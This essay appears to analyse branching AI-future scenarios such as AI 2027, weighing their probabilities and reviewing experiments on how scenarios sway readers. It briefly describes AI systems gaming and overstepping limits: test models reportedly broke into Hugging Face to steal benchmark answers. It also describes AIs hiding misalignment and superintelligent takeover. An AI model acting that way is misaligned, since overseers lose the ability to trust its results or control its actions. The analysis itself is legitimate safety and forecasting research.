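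In the fast branch, AI helps invent brain-like algorithms that need about a thousandth as much data. The company delays a couple of months to work out how to make its next AI love humans, and by the end of that summer the AI is superintelligent. It loves humans much as a child loves toys, and then outgrows them. It spreads through the galaxy, and about a century later it converts the solar system into machinery for its own satisfaction.

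In the slow branch, AIs learn on the job, so progress depends on how widely people use them. China builds robots and chips more cheaply, takes the lead, and trains an aligned superintelligence in June 2035, and America surrenders. The Chinese leadership keeps most of the galaxies, gives the rest to people in other countries, and has its AI enforce basic rules against suffering.

Dean says in a disclaimer that the point is not that China is better than America at keeping AI under control, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion. A short race favours America, which starts with more computing power, and leaves little time for alignment. A long race gives China time to outbuild America and researchers time to make AI safe. This reasoning is sensible, but it means that how fast AI improves, which country wins, and whether people stay in control all vary together. Dean's two branches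 leave out a slow race that America wins and a fast one that ends well.

The slow branch is not obviously hopeful either. Kokotajlo thinks its ending is plausible and "the thing to hope for", but worries about much worse ones. A reader in the comments doubted that China could win so completely. The reader argued that however good China's defences were, America could threaten it with cheap weapons, such as a nuclear bomb in a shipping container docked near a major city, which would leave two hostile superpowers instead of one. Dean calls the endings the weakest part of the story.

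### What extra forks add

More forks let authors vary one thing at a time. If Dean had split each branch again by whether the alignment work succeeded, readers could have compared a fast race that goes well with one that goes badly. CFG comes closer to this in Take-off, where both paths move at the same pace and differ mainly in the AIs' loyalty.

A larger set of scenarios can also include outcomes between ruin and paradise. In CFG's Multipolar world, nobody wins the arms race, inspectors watch the datacentres, and restrictions on commercial AI crash the markets. In The agent economy, some people start new businesses with the help of AI while others lose their careers. Most readers would struggle to call either ending a triumph or a disaster, and both seem at least as likely as human extinction or a happy life in space.

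This variety is useful for testing policies. Suppose an official in Brussels is considering a ban on releasing very large open models, which anyone can download and modify. Decentralised mayhem makes a strong case for the ban. In that story, hackers strip the safeguards from such a model, and America, the EU and China all later ban open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In Silicon blackmail, an American order against open models above the same threshold makes Europeans dependent on a few American companies, which can then threaten to leave. An official who read only one of these stories would probably be too confident in one answer.

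CFG also lists four assumptions at the start of each scenario, so readers can check them separately from the plot. Plateau assumes that AI agents keep struggling with long tasks, and in its story progress has largely flattened by late 2026. But the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that the length of software tasks that leading models can finish about half the time rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Readers can therefore set Plateau aside, at least on its original dates, and still use the other four scenarios.

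Findings that hold across the whole set are harder to judge. The main finding in the Centre for Future Generations' *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* is that society changes significantly in all five scenarios. The team chose the scenarios partly for their relevance to policy, so a future in which little changed was unlikely to be included. This makes the finding weaker evidence than it would be if the five were a fair sample of possible futures.

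### What extra forks cost

Every additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of possible stories, so authors who include more questions have to discard more of the combinations. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), an earlier British set, began with five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. According to the newer report, the team cut these to 13, and experts voted for the final five, none of which has a paired ending.

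The earlier British set contains no scenario that is mostly favourable, because its writers wanted every one to challenge policymakers. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. Its team considered these less relevant to people preparing for trouble, but not unlikely. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier scholar's view that scenarios are "always selective and political". This selectivity can be harder to notice in a large set than in a single story, since five scenarios look more like a complete survey than one does.

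More forks also leave less room for detail. CFG's team says it left out most of the disruption to daily life to keep the set readable. The cognitive revolution covers almost three years in one stage, and a single sentence introduces both basic income in most countries and the beginnings of a world government. Readers don't learn who runs this government or whether anyone voted for it.

Ten endings are also hard to remember, even with catchy names. CFG reuses its invented companies across scenarios, which helps with comparison but makes it hard to form a view of any one company. For example, FrontierAI finds the deception detector in Licensed utopia, but in Take-off it sidelines employees who worry about deception.

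The biggest drawback of having several forks is probably that readers lose a clear choice. After reading *AI 2027*, they can say how they would have voted on the committee. In CFG's set, the Plateau, Diplomacy and Take-off forks depend largely on how the technology turns out, and the Arms race fork depends on the Chinese president, so an official can prepare for the outcomes but can't choose between them.

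Knowing which endings are likelier would help readers, but CFG decided against giving probabilities, to keep attention on the decisions that lead to each outcome. The British office gives none either. Readers must therefore decide whether an AI takeover deserves as much of their time as a dispute over European regulation. Dean's advice to other writers would partly remedy this. He suggests that anyone who wants to branch a story write one branch for the 30th percentile of their forecast of takeoff speed and another for the 70th. Readers would then at least know that the author considered neither branch extreme.

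The experts who reviewed CFG's drafts could judge whether the stories were plausible, but not whether reading them leads to better plans. Departments across the British government have used the earlier Government Office for Science scenarios to test policies, and the office says they are in regular demand, but popularity is weak evidence that they work. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that scenario planning reduces biases such as tunnel vision is mixed.

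## What a fork says about what depends on what

The importance of the committee's vote in *AI 2027* depends on how much slowing down changes the chance of a good outcome. That difference is P(G|S) − P(G|not S), where G is a good outcome and S is the choice to slow down.

In a story with one good branch and one bad one, read literally, the probability of G is 1 after slowing down and 0 after racing, so the difference is 1, the largest possible. Few people would defend that figure for a vote by ten people, and Kokotajlo and colleagues certainly wouldn't, since they say the slowdown ending needs luck. But a story with two endings has no obvious way to show a difference of 0.1 or 0.3.

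### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that after a vote to slow down, five more things have to go right, such as researchers finding a training method that works and China staying out of a war. Each has a 0.7 chance, given that the ones before it went right, so the chance that all five do is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. Suppose also that the chance of a good outcome without a slowdown is 0.05. The vote then raises the chance of a good outcome by at least 0.17 − 0.05, or about 0.12.

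A drug that raised survival from 5% to 17% would be a major advance, and patients would be right to take it. But most of them would still die, so its maker couldn't honestly advertise it with a photograph of a recovered patient next to one of a grave.

The result is very sensitive to the chance of each step. The five-step route has a 0.59 chance of success if each step has a 0.9 chance, and a 0.03 chance if each step has a 0.5 chance. Each step's chance also assumes that the earlier steps went right. A team good enough to manage the first step is more likely to manage the second, so the later chances should often be higher than they would be in isolation. Ignoring this can make a plan look hopeless just because it has been divided into more steps.

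Some steps may also be much harder than others. In the slowdown ending, researchers take about three months after the vote to find a training method that works. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo scoffs at the idea that anyone could solve alignment in three months. He says a clever misaligned AI could hide its faults until it was too late, so researchers can't rely on quick feedback and may have to stop and start again several times on the way to superintelligence. If finding the method had a chance of 0.1 instead of 0.7, the chance of completing all five steps would fall from 0.17 to about 0.02.

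But 0.17 is only a lower bound on P(G|S), because it counts one route. After a slowdown, alignment might prove easier than expected, or a failed step might frighten governments into a longer pause. In the essay for MIRI, Harms suggests that people who reached 2050 without handing the planet over to AI would probably be safe. If one in five of the worlds where the five-step route fails still turned out well, P(G|S) would be about 0.33 (0.17 + 0.83 × 0.2), and the vote would add 0.28.

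The 0.05 has to cover every good route that begins with racing. Someone who thinks alignment is easy might say 0.4 instead. We could then conclude very little from the five-step route, because 0.17 minus 0.4 is negative and we wouldn't know how much the other routes add. The race ending can't settle this disagreement, because one believable story of ruin shows that a race could end that way, but not that 95% of races would.

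The answer also depends on what counts as a good outcome. The slowdown ending leaves open whether the Oversight Committee ever gives up its control of the AIs. If a reader counts permanent rule by the committee as a bad outcome and gives it even odds, the five-step route's chance of a good outcome falls to about 0.08. If the chance of a good outcome after racing also halves, to 0.025, the vote raises the chance of a good outcome by about 0.06 instead of 0.12.

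Even correct probabilities can mislead if the people who slow down differ from the people who race. Suppose half of all committees are careful and half are careless. Careful ones vote to slow down 80% of the time and careless ones 20%. Careful committees get a good outcome 40% of the time however they vote, and careless ones 10%. P(G|S) is then 0.34 and P(G|not S) is 0.16. The vote seems to raise the probability of a good outcome by 0.18, although in this example it has no effect.

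A shared opening protects readers from this mistake because the same ten people see the same evidence in both branches. The protection is weaker if those people's personalities change after the fork. If decent people win the power struggles only in the hopeful branch, some of that branch's success is due to them and not to the vote.

### The opening and the missing endings

This matters only if events lead to the vote. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a leading company finds worrying but inconclusive evidence against its best AI while a rival is close behind, and a 0.5 chance that it then slows down. The chance of the whole hopeful story is about 0.017 (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.17). Persuading such a company to slow down adds at least 0.12 if the situation arises, but only about 0.024 when averaged over all futures. A choice can matter greatly for the people who face it and still be a poor focus for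 everyone else's efforts if it is unlikely to arise.

*AI 2027* describes its forecast up to 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, and says the progress it places in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, this progress would take until the end of 2031, giving Congress, the courts and the voters in a presidential election time to intervene before any such committee vote.

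Harms also found the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Real years contain tariffs, terrorist attacks, wars and criminal chief executives, and Harms thought such surprises could slow AI down more than they could speed it up. Adding a few would make the scenario more realistic but less likely to come true, because each particular surprise is improbable. Surprises could upset either branch, but would probably damage the hopeful one more, because it needs a long series of things to go right.

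Two branches also leave out half the combinations of choice and outcome. With the invented figures and an even chance of each vote, the possibilities are:

| Choice | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 8.5% | 41.5% |
| Race | 2.5% | 47.5% |

A paired ending normally shows a slowdown that works and a race that fails, which together cover 56% of the cases. In most of the rest, people slow down and things go badly anyway. On these figures, a failed slowdown is almost five times as likely as a successful one, yet *AI 2027* has no such ending. CFG comes closer with Unstable pause, in which governments ban new releases but alignment research still falls behind.

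In this example, the two published endings aren't equally likely either. The race ending is more than five times as likely as the other, although AI 2027 presents them as equal options under the heading "Choose Your Ending".

### Who could make the choice

The two endings in *Manna* differ because of who owns the machines, and nobody in the novel could decide that with a single choice. Australia's ownership rules come from a billion separate purchases, and America's come from decades of laws, investments and inaction. Brain's comparison therefore supports a claim about institutions, that life with robots is better when everyone owns them equally. It gives an individual American much less guidance on what to do, apart from buying a share early.

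*AI 2027* has the clearest choice of the three, since a specific group of people has to vote on a specific question. But the introduction to *AI 2040*, by mostly the same authors, says they don't expect whoever wins the race to slow down unilaterally. If they are right, the vote that begins the slowdown ending is unlikely, and the ending also depends on luck after the vote.

Events in 2026 give some support to this view. AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. Experts told Fortune that no company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals might overtake it. The companies wanted the government to apply the same rules to all of them at once. OpenBrain's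 committee avoids this problem because it includes the President, who can shut down the company's American rivals.

In AI 2040, the choice belongs to two governments. An American president can offer a deal but can't accept it for China, so the value of making the offer depends partly on the chance that China accepts. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that even the leading country has a selfish reason to hold back and make a deal. Nuclear weapons hardly ever endanger their owners and are little use in domestic politics, but superintelligence could turn on its owner or help a president become a dictator.

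### Choices before the fork

By the time of the vote in *AI 2027*, earlier decisions have made it harder to slow down. OpenBrain has adopted neuralese, and it has failed to stop China from stealing Agent-2. In mid-2026 DeepCent was about six months behind, so better security might have left the committee more time. OpenBrain also chose to automate its own research early. Kokotajlo says it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last. If OpenBrain had done so, the committee might never have had to vote on Agent-4.

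Preparation matters even more for a treaty, because a president can't choose an option that nobody has built. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) dispute the common argument that the United States would have to race because it couldn't check whether China was slowing down too. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 petition asked for the ability to slow down, not yet for a slowdown.

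The think tank IFP found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but much less agreement on how far this would accelerate AI or how dangerous it would be. It still thought some preparation worthwhile, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new datacentres. Kokotajlo lists specific early steps, including chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers, and limits on how companies divide their computing power, for example 80% for serving customers and 20% for research.

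Where an author puts the fork therefore affects what readers think is important. In the worked example, the vote to slow down raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.05 to 0.17. Suppose the story instead started after that vote and forked at the first of the five steps, say whether the researchers' lie detector works. Counting only the five-step route, the chance would be 0.24 (0.7^4) if the detector worked and zero if it didn't, so the detector would look twice as important as the vote. There is still a good reason to put the fork at the vote, because people can choose how to vote but not whether a lie detector will work.

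Some preparations are useful whichever branch a story takes. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* recommends building resilience in cybersecurity, the economy and sources of information, all of which would help in several of its scenarios. Readers comparing two endings can easily overlook measures that would improve both.

### What forks do well

People who favour racing often say that there is no alternative. Even an unlikely hopeful branch can counter this claim, because one believable route shows that an alternative exists. This is probably the strongest argument for writing forks. Harms thought the race ending was much closer to the truth than the slowdown ending, but still considered it very important not to assume that people must race or can't make binding agreements.

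A shared opening also makes it easier to trace why the endings differ. In *Manna*, a reader has to guess how much of the contrast comes from ownership and how much from Australia's recruitment and training. In *AI 2027*, the endings split at a vote in October 2027, so readers can ask whether each later difference follows from that vote.

A detailed fork also gives readers more specific claims to dispute than a general statement that AI policy matters. AI 2027 invited readers to write their own branches from wherever they thought the story first went wrong, and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones. In an essay that goes through the story almost month by month, Harms writes only "Full agreement" for late 2026, but doubts that China would use up its spies to steal Agent-2 in February 2027 and expects Agent-4 to arrive later than September.

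The AI Futures Project later changed its premises in the same way. Comparing its 2026 scenario about competing AIs with *AI 2027* shows how much of the older story depended on a single dominant company.

### False choices and hidden luck

One criticism of paired endings is that they offer a false choice. This is partly true of AI 2027. It says that many other branches were explored but gives none of them an ending, and a reader who sees only "race" and "slowdown" may feel pressed to join a side. A third ending with a different kind of failure would have helped, perhaps one in which people keep control of their AIs and then use them to fight each other.

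*AI 2040* does better because it compares five plans and treats a complete shutdown as a serious alternative. The AI Futures Project also asks critics to judge Plan A against the best existing plans, not "some hazy but pleasant fantasy". That is fair, and it shows how strongly the judgment depends on what "not S" means. Plan A will look far better compared with an unrestrained race than with another careful plan.

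The charge of hidden luck is harder to judge. A choice can be valuable because it gives people a chance to be lucky, so luck in the hopeful branch isn't necessarily cheating. Researchers who slow down, for example, have time to test many training methods, and one might work. That possibility belongs in P(G|S), as long as the author accounts for how likely it is. A reader can test luck that doesn't come from the choice by imagining it in the bad branch. If a discovery or a sensible official could just as easily have appeared there, and would have rescued that branch too, the author has favoured the hopeful one.

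*AI 2027* passes this test on Agent-4's hidden research, which people could have understood in either branch. It does less well on politics. Harms thought it was far too hopeful for the slowdown ending to have no partisan conflict before the election, and expected Trump to seek a third term and cause splits that might wreck the cooperation. A vote about Agent-4 wouldn't obviously prevent that. *AI 2027* does acknowledge relying on luck, but only after the end of the slowdown branch, when readers have already seen everything work out.

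### Forks that begin with the public

In most of these stories, ordinary people do surprisingly little after the plot splits. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that writers should model AI futures as branching social and technical pathways, instead of describing a technology's progress and then adding its effects on society. Jedlička mainly criticises two accounts of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence to AI without much resistance. Jedlička finds this lack of resistance implausible because disruptive technologies have often provoked organised revolts, such as the Luddites' attacks on textile machinery in 1811–12.

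Jedlička identifies several social processes that could start a new branch. Even false beliefs can have large effects, as when customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Early decisions can be hard to reverse. Britain settled a dispute between railway gauges by law in 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. Some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may feel that AI threatens their freedom and organise against it.

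The paper's "social singularity" is a break in society caused by people expecting superintelligence, so it could come before superintelligence itself. It might even prevent superintelligence, which would make the prediction self-defeating. A story about such a break would need to fork well before any company had an Agent-4. *AI 2027* mentions a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington in 2026, and its slowdown vote is partly a response to public pressure. But the public is just as angry in the race ending, where the committee ignores it. A writer following Jedlička might instead fork the story at the protest, depending on whether ten thousand or several million people marched.

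Jedlička's argument also makes a single S look too simple. The United States, China and the European Union have different laws and institutions, so they could slow down at different times, in different ways or not at all. The paper suggests that *AI 2027* may be closer to reality than the gradual accounts in this respect, because it includes a race between two countries.

The weakness is that these processes could explain almost anything. Attachment accounts for people who welcome AI and resentment for those who resist it, but a forecaster needs to know which will be stronger, and where. Jedlička acknowledges that the paper provides no systematic procedure for building scenarios and leaves later research to specify when each process becomes decisive. Until that is done, forecasters have a good reason to add social forks but little help in choosing among them.

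### What an honest fork would disclose

In an honest fork, the author would give rough odds for the shared opening, for each choice at the fork, and for a good outcome after each choice. The author would also define a good outcome and list the later successes that the hopeful branch needs, marking those that the choice can't bring about. Finally, the author would name the people who could really make the choice, the date by which they would have to prepare for it, and the most likely ending that the story leaves out.

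Writers have already done parts of this. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) gave the risk of an AI takeover under each of five plans. He put it at 7% under Plan A, which has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He published these figures nine months before *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote and which letters its plans slightly differently.

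Greenblatt concludes that efforts should mainly go towards Plans C and D, which need much less political will than Plan A. In Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on safety, and in Plan D a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. A story that set Plan A beside Plan E would lead most readers to conclude that they should work for Plan A. But the 68-point gap between those plans doesn't show where effort will do the most good, because that also depends on how likely people are to bring each plan about. The gap may also exaggerate the effect of the plans themselves, since a world with enough political will for Plan A would probably be safer in other ways too.

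McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a more systematic approach on the debate about AI risk. They asked experts to build simple networks of forecasting questions, in which the answer to one question changes the odds on others. An author could use such a network to choose where to put a fork, by finding a question that somebody has the power to decide and whose answer would greatly change the forecast.

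The numbers would still be rough. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out that forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, but that nobody can count how many civilisations have survived the arrival of advanced AI. It also warns that experts' answers vary with the wording of the question. Ranges would therefore be more honest than single figures, and authors who disagree could each give their own.

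Rough numbers are still better than leaving readers to infer the odds from the tone. The blog Bayesian Investor observed that Plan A's tone suggests the handover to AIs in 2040 will go well, although its authors seem careful not to say so. One sentence beside that scene could give Kokotajlo's estimate of about 15% for catastrophe under the plan. In *AI 2027*, an equally short note at the committee's vote could give how often the authors expect such a committee to slow down, and how often they think everyone dies even when it does.

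## What readers take from good and bad scenarios

When an author doesn't say how likely each ending is, readers have to judge for themselves. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, mostly using stories a few sentences long, and have found that a story can make an outcome seem more likely without adding any evidence for it.

### Why detail persuades

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 245 students in April 1982 to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Half of them estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second event is only one of the ways the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 3.1% for the earthquake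 and flood, and 2.2% for a flood anywhere in North America.

Professionals made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%. Each participant saw only one version, so, as the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, the first group can't have taken the question to mean a break without an invasion.

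Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. If Russia had invaded Poland, a break in relations would have been quite likely, and thinking of this led people to overestimate the chance that both would happen.

Another of their problems supports this explanation. They told 115 students about Mr. F., whom a health survey had picked at random, and 58% said he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the researchers gave the age to an unrelated Mr. G. instead, only 29% made the mistake. The extra detail was much more persuasive when it helped to explain the outcome, as nearly every detail in *AI 2027* does.

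Tversky and Kahneman also warned that judging probabilities from scenarios leads people to overestimate a plan's chance of success. A single story can show the likely steps by which a plan usually succeeds, but it can't cover the many ways the plan could fail, each of them unlikely. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has this problem because it shows people finding one workable route through a long list of dangers. Detail also makes the race ending more convincing. Readers who have followed the AIs through the arms race and the fake peace may find human extinction in 2030 more believable than if someone had simply asked them about it.

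The experiments don't measure how large this effect would be for AI. The forecasters' estimates differed by only a third of a percentage point, and all were close to zero. Pointing out the mistake can also help. In a problem about betting on rolls of a die, 76% of 88 students picked the correct argument when the researchers set it beside the tempting one. A similar argument was much less effective in a problem about a woman's job and politics, which is closer to how people think about characters in a story.

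### Imagining one result

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record.

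Carroll asked some students to explain the event as well as imagine it, but this made no further difference. He concluded that an outcome seems more likely once it comes easily to mind. A writer who spends months on one ending would be especially prone to this effect, which fits the AI Futures Project's own warning that scenarios can make their authors overconfident.

In Carroll's election, a second scenario could cancel out the effect of the first, because a better chance for Carter meant a worse one for Ford. But *AI 2027* leaves many possible outcomes without an ending, including a slowdown that fails. If each published ending comes to seem likelier, these other outcomes may seem less likely merely because nobody wrote them.

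### Seeing both sides

Companies often write several scenarios to keep planners from being too sure of one future. The experiments give little evidence that this works. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people no scenario, one or two, then asked them for forecasts covering the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and people who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than people who read one.

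Kuhn and Sniezek measured uncertainty separately, from the ranges people gave around their forecasts, which did depend on the number and type of scenarios they had read. The two measures can differ because someone can give a wide range and still feel sure of it. In an earlier experiment by Paul Schoemaker, business students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. But he had no control group, so something other than the scenarios may have widened the ranges, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) note in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*.

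Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested the effect of giving people a good and a bad scenario together in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*. They showed 68 business students the past 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets, and asked them to forecast the next week's demand and decide how many of each to make. One group of 23 saw only these figures, another 23 also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and the other 22 read strongly worded versions. In one pair, the good scenario was that customers liked the phone and demand might rise, and the bad one was that a dispute with a supplier might interrupt production.

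The researchers had generated the figures, so they knew that the best forecast was always 125 units. Students without scenarios missed it by 16.9 units on average. Those with the mild pair missed by 24.3 and those with the strong pair by 23.4. A commercial forecasting program, which used only the past figures, missed by 10.7. The scenarios also led to worse production decisions. Expected sales were 665 units without scenarios, 628 with the mild pair and 643 with the strong one.

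The paired scenarios also did not make students appreciate how much demand could vary. The true standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 12.5 units for half the products and 25 for the others. The students' answers implied only about 5 or 6 for both kinds, with or without scenarios.

Goodwin and colleagues think the students paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest week and discounted the other. People already tend to read too much into the most recent figure. If demand had just risen, the optimistic scenario seemed to confirm a trend, even though the rise was random noise. The students still found the scenarios helpful, rating their usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5.

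Something similar could happen to readers of *AI 2027*. They may find the race ending obviously right if they read it in a week when an AI has broken into another company's computers, or prefer the slowdown ending if they read it after a successful summit. Nobody has shown this effect for AI stories, but if it exists, it would be a good reason to ask people for their forecasts more than once.

Two other experiments provide the closest evidence on paired endings. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gonul and colleagues (2019) asked people to forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming that a particular scenario came true. Some people saw only that scenario, while others also saw its opposite. The second scenario should have made no difference, since everyone was asked to assume the first.

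*Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020) found that people made higher forecasts for the best case if they had also seen the worst case, and lower forecasts for the worst case if they had also seen the best. They were also more confident. If this carries over to AI stories, reading both endings will make the slowdown ending seem better and the race ending seem worse than reading either one alone, so the gap between the two choices will look bigger.

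Experienced people working on real decisions did somewhat better. Phadnis and colleagues ran workshops for American transport agencies. The experts who attended, including company executives and government planners, each judged a list of possible investments for the next 30 years, such as roads, railways and ports. They then spent a morning on one scenario and an afternoon comparing three or four.

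At a state transport department, the scenarios changed 55% of 343 judgements but did not clearly change overall confidence. At a seaport, they changed 69% of 285 judgements, while average confidence stayed at 81%. The experts liked an investment more after a scenario in which it proved useful and less after one in which it didn't. They also came to prefer more flexible investments. These studies also had no control groups, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. The results suggest that officials who read *AI 2040* will like Plan A more because it succeeds in the story, and that they should also read a story in which it fails.

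### Dystopias and the will to act

A story can be poor at improving forecasts and still get people to do something. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) tested whether dystopian fiction changes political attitudes. They ran three experiments with 272 adults and more than 700 college-age people, who read passages from a novel and watched clips from its film version. Afterwards they used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how justified various actions would be against an unjust government. Across the three experiments, 550 people had either seen *The Hunger Games* or seen nothing, and their average ratings were:

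| Action | Saw nothing | Saw *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damaging property | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

Another dystopian series, *Divergent*, had similar effects on the ratings of violence. Violent clips from the *Fast and Furious* films did not, so the politics of the story seem to matter more than the fighting. In the third experiment, some people instead saw real news about anti-government protests in Thailand. Jones and Paris write in Good Authority, a political science site, that the news had little effect and that the fiction made people more willing to justify violent rebellion.

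The third experiment is weaker evidence than that suggests. The *Hunger Games* group rated violent protest and armed rebellion about 5 points higher than the group that saw nothing, but the difference could have been due to chance. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the expected direction and make it easier to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

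Trust in politicians didn't fall, and the results don't support the common worry that dark stories make people cynical or passive. But people who had seen *The Hunger Games* were not clearly more likely to say they would sign a petition, volunteer or contact their representative (63 against 60 on a similar scale). The fiction made extreme action seem more acceptable but did little to increase people's willingness to take part in the ordinary politics that most writers of AI scenarios hope to encourage.

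*The Hunger Games* also has a heroine who fights back. Young people in Jones and Paris's focus groups said that such stories made them feel that even ordinary people could challenge the status quo. *Manna*'s America offers no such example, and in the race ending of *AI 2027* the public protests and loses, so these stories might have a different effect. None of the groups in Jones and Paris's experiments saw a hopeful story, so we can't tell whether hope would have moved people more than fear, or whether the two work better together.

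A story's effect may also depend on its audience. Good Authority reports on research which found that films about killer robots don't affect the general public's attitude to autonomous weapons, but do seem to influence people who consume a lot of science fiction. Many readers of *AI 2027* probably belong to the second group.

### Recent experiments involving AI

In *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers had people write personalised stories with an AI to help them imagine distant policy risks. One case involved satellites and another involved cuts to science funding. The stories made the risks feel closer but changed attitudes less reliably. The same increase in closeness went with a change in attitude about 50% larger for satellites than for science funding. The researchers suspect that people already had firmer views on science funding, where ideology explained more of the differences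 between people.

They also suggest that the AI may help mainly by giving people enough structure to imagine an episode for themselves, rather than by writing a complete story. If so, a tabletop exercise might move people more than a finished scenario.

Other experiments do ask people to read about dangerous AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read a packet of articles. Most packets differed in whether they described AI in human terms. A "Doomsday" packet, with articles about severe risks to society, was included to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all. No packet was about AI turning out well.

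*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with AI experts. The researchers randomly assigned each expert one of four readings: an excerpt from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. They chose Aschenbrenner's piece because it is a vivid near-future scenario.

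None of these three experiments tests a paired ending. Readers of *Situational Awareness* can be compared with readers of Joy, but not with people who read the same story with a second outcome. Computing researchers have also written many scenarios. Barnett and colleagues found 59 papers that used them over ten years, 21 mainly about AI. Researchers mostly used them to learn what people need, provoke ethical reflection or anticipate risks. Barnett and colleagues identified five main aims, and testing whether a scenario improves its readers' judgement was not among them.

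### From phone sales to superintelligence

The experiment on phones and tablets probably exaggerates how much scenarios harm forecasts. Its demand figures came from a formula, so the supplier dispute had no effect on the right answer and could only mislead. Real scenarios can contain useful information. For instance, *AI 2027* explains how an AI might hide its goals during training, and a reader who didn't know this was possible could make better forecasts afterwards.

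The overconfidence result probably carries over better, because it doesn't depend on whether the scenarios were true. The students saw two opposite outcomes for every product and still gave ranges that were far too narrow. Readers of *AI 2027* have even less evidence to correct their estimates, because there has been no previous transition to superintelligence.

The product scenarios were also only a paragraph each, whereas *AI 2027* takes hours to read. A researcher who studies the effects of stories writes in The Conversation's *Could The Hunger Games turn your teen into a revolutionary?* that attitudes change more when readers lose themselves in a story. A long scenario may therefore have a stronger effect than a short one on people who enjoy it, but almost none on people who give up after the first page.

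Findings about climate messages would have a different limitation. Most people have heard about climate change for decades and know roughly which side they are on. If *The As-If Machine* is right that stories change settled views less, a message that fails on climate could still work on AI. Climate messages can also recommend familiar actions, such as flying less or voting for a carbon tax, while the main decision in *AI 2027* is made by an Oversight Committee that few readers could join.

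The most important difference is that the product scenarios didn't branch from a choice. One described a popular phone and the other a supplier's dispute, and the students couldn't choose between them. The results therefore can't show whether readers overestimate the effect of a choice, the main danger of a paired ending.

### An experiment with *AI 2027*

A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could recruit people who haven't read *AI 2027*, ask for their views, give them all the shared opening, and then divide them at random into five groups:

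| Group | Reading after the shared opening |
|---|---|
| 1 | Two factual articles about AI |
| 2 | The race ending and one article |
| 3 | The slowdown ending and one article |
| 4 | Both endings, in random order |
| 5 | Both endings, with the authors' rough odds at the vote |

Each article should be about as long as an ending. Otherwise, people who read both endings would also spend more time thinking about AI, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the endings or the extra time had changed their minds.

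Afterwards, everyone would imagine 100 committees in OpenBrain's position and divide them among four results: slowing down and ending well, slowing down and ending badly, racing and ending well, and racing and ending badly. Someone who answers 25, 25, 10 and 40 thinks that half the committees would slow down, and that slowing down raises the chance of a good ending from 20% (10 out of 50) to 50% (25 out of 50). The researchers would have to define a good ending in advance.

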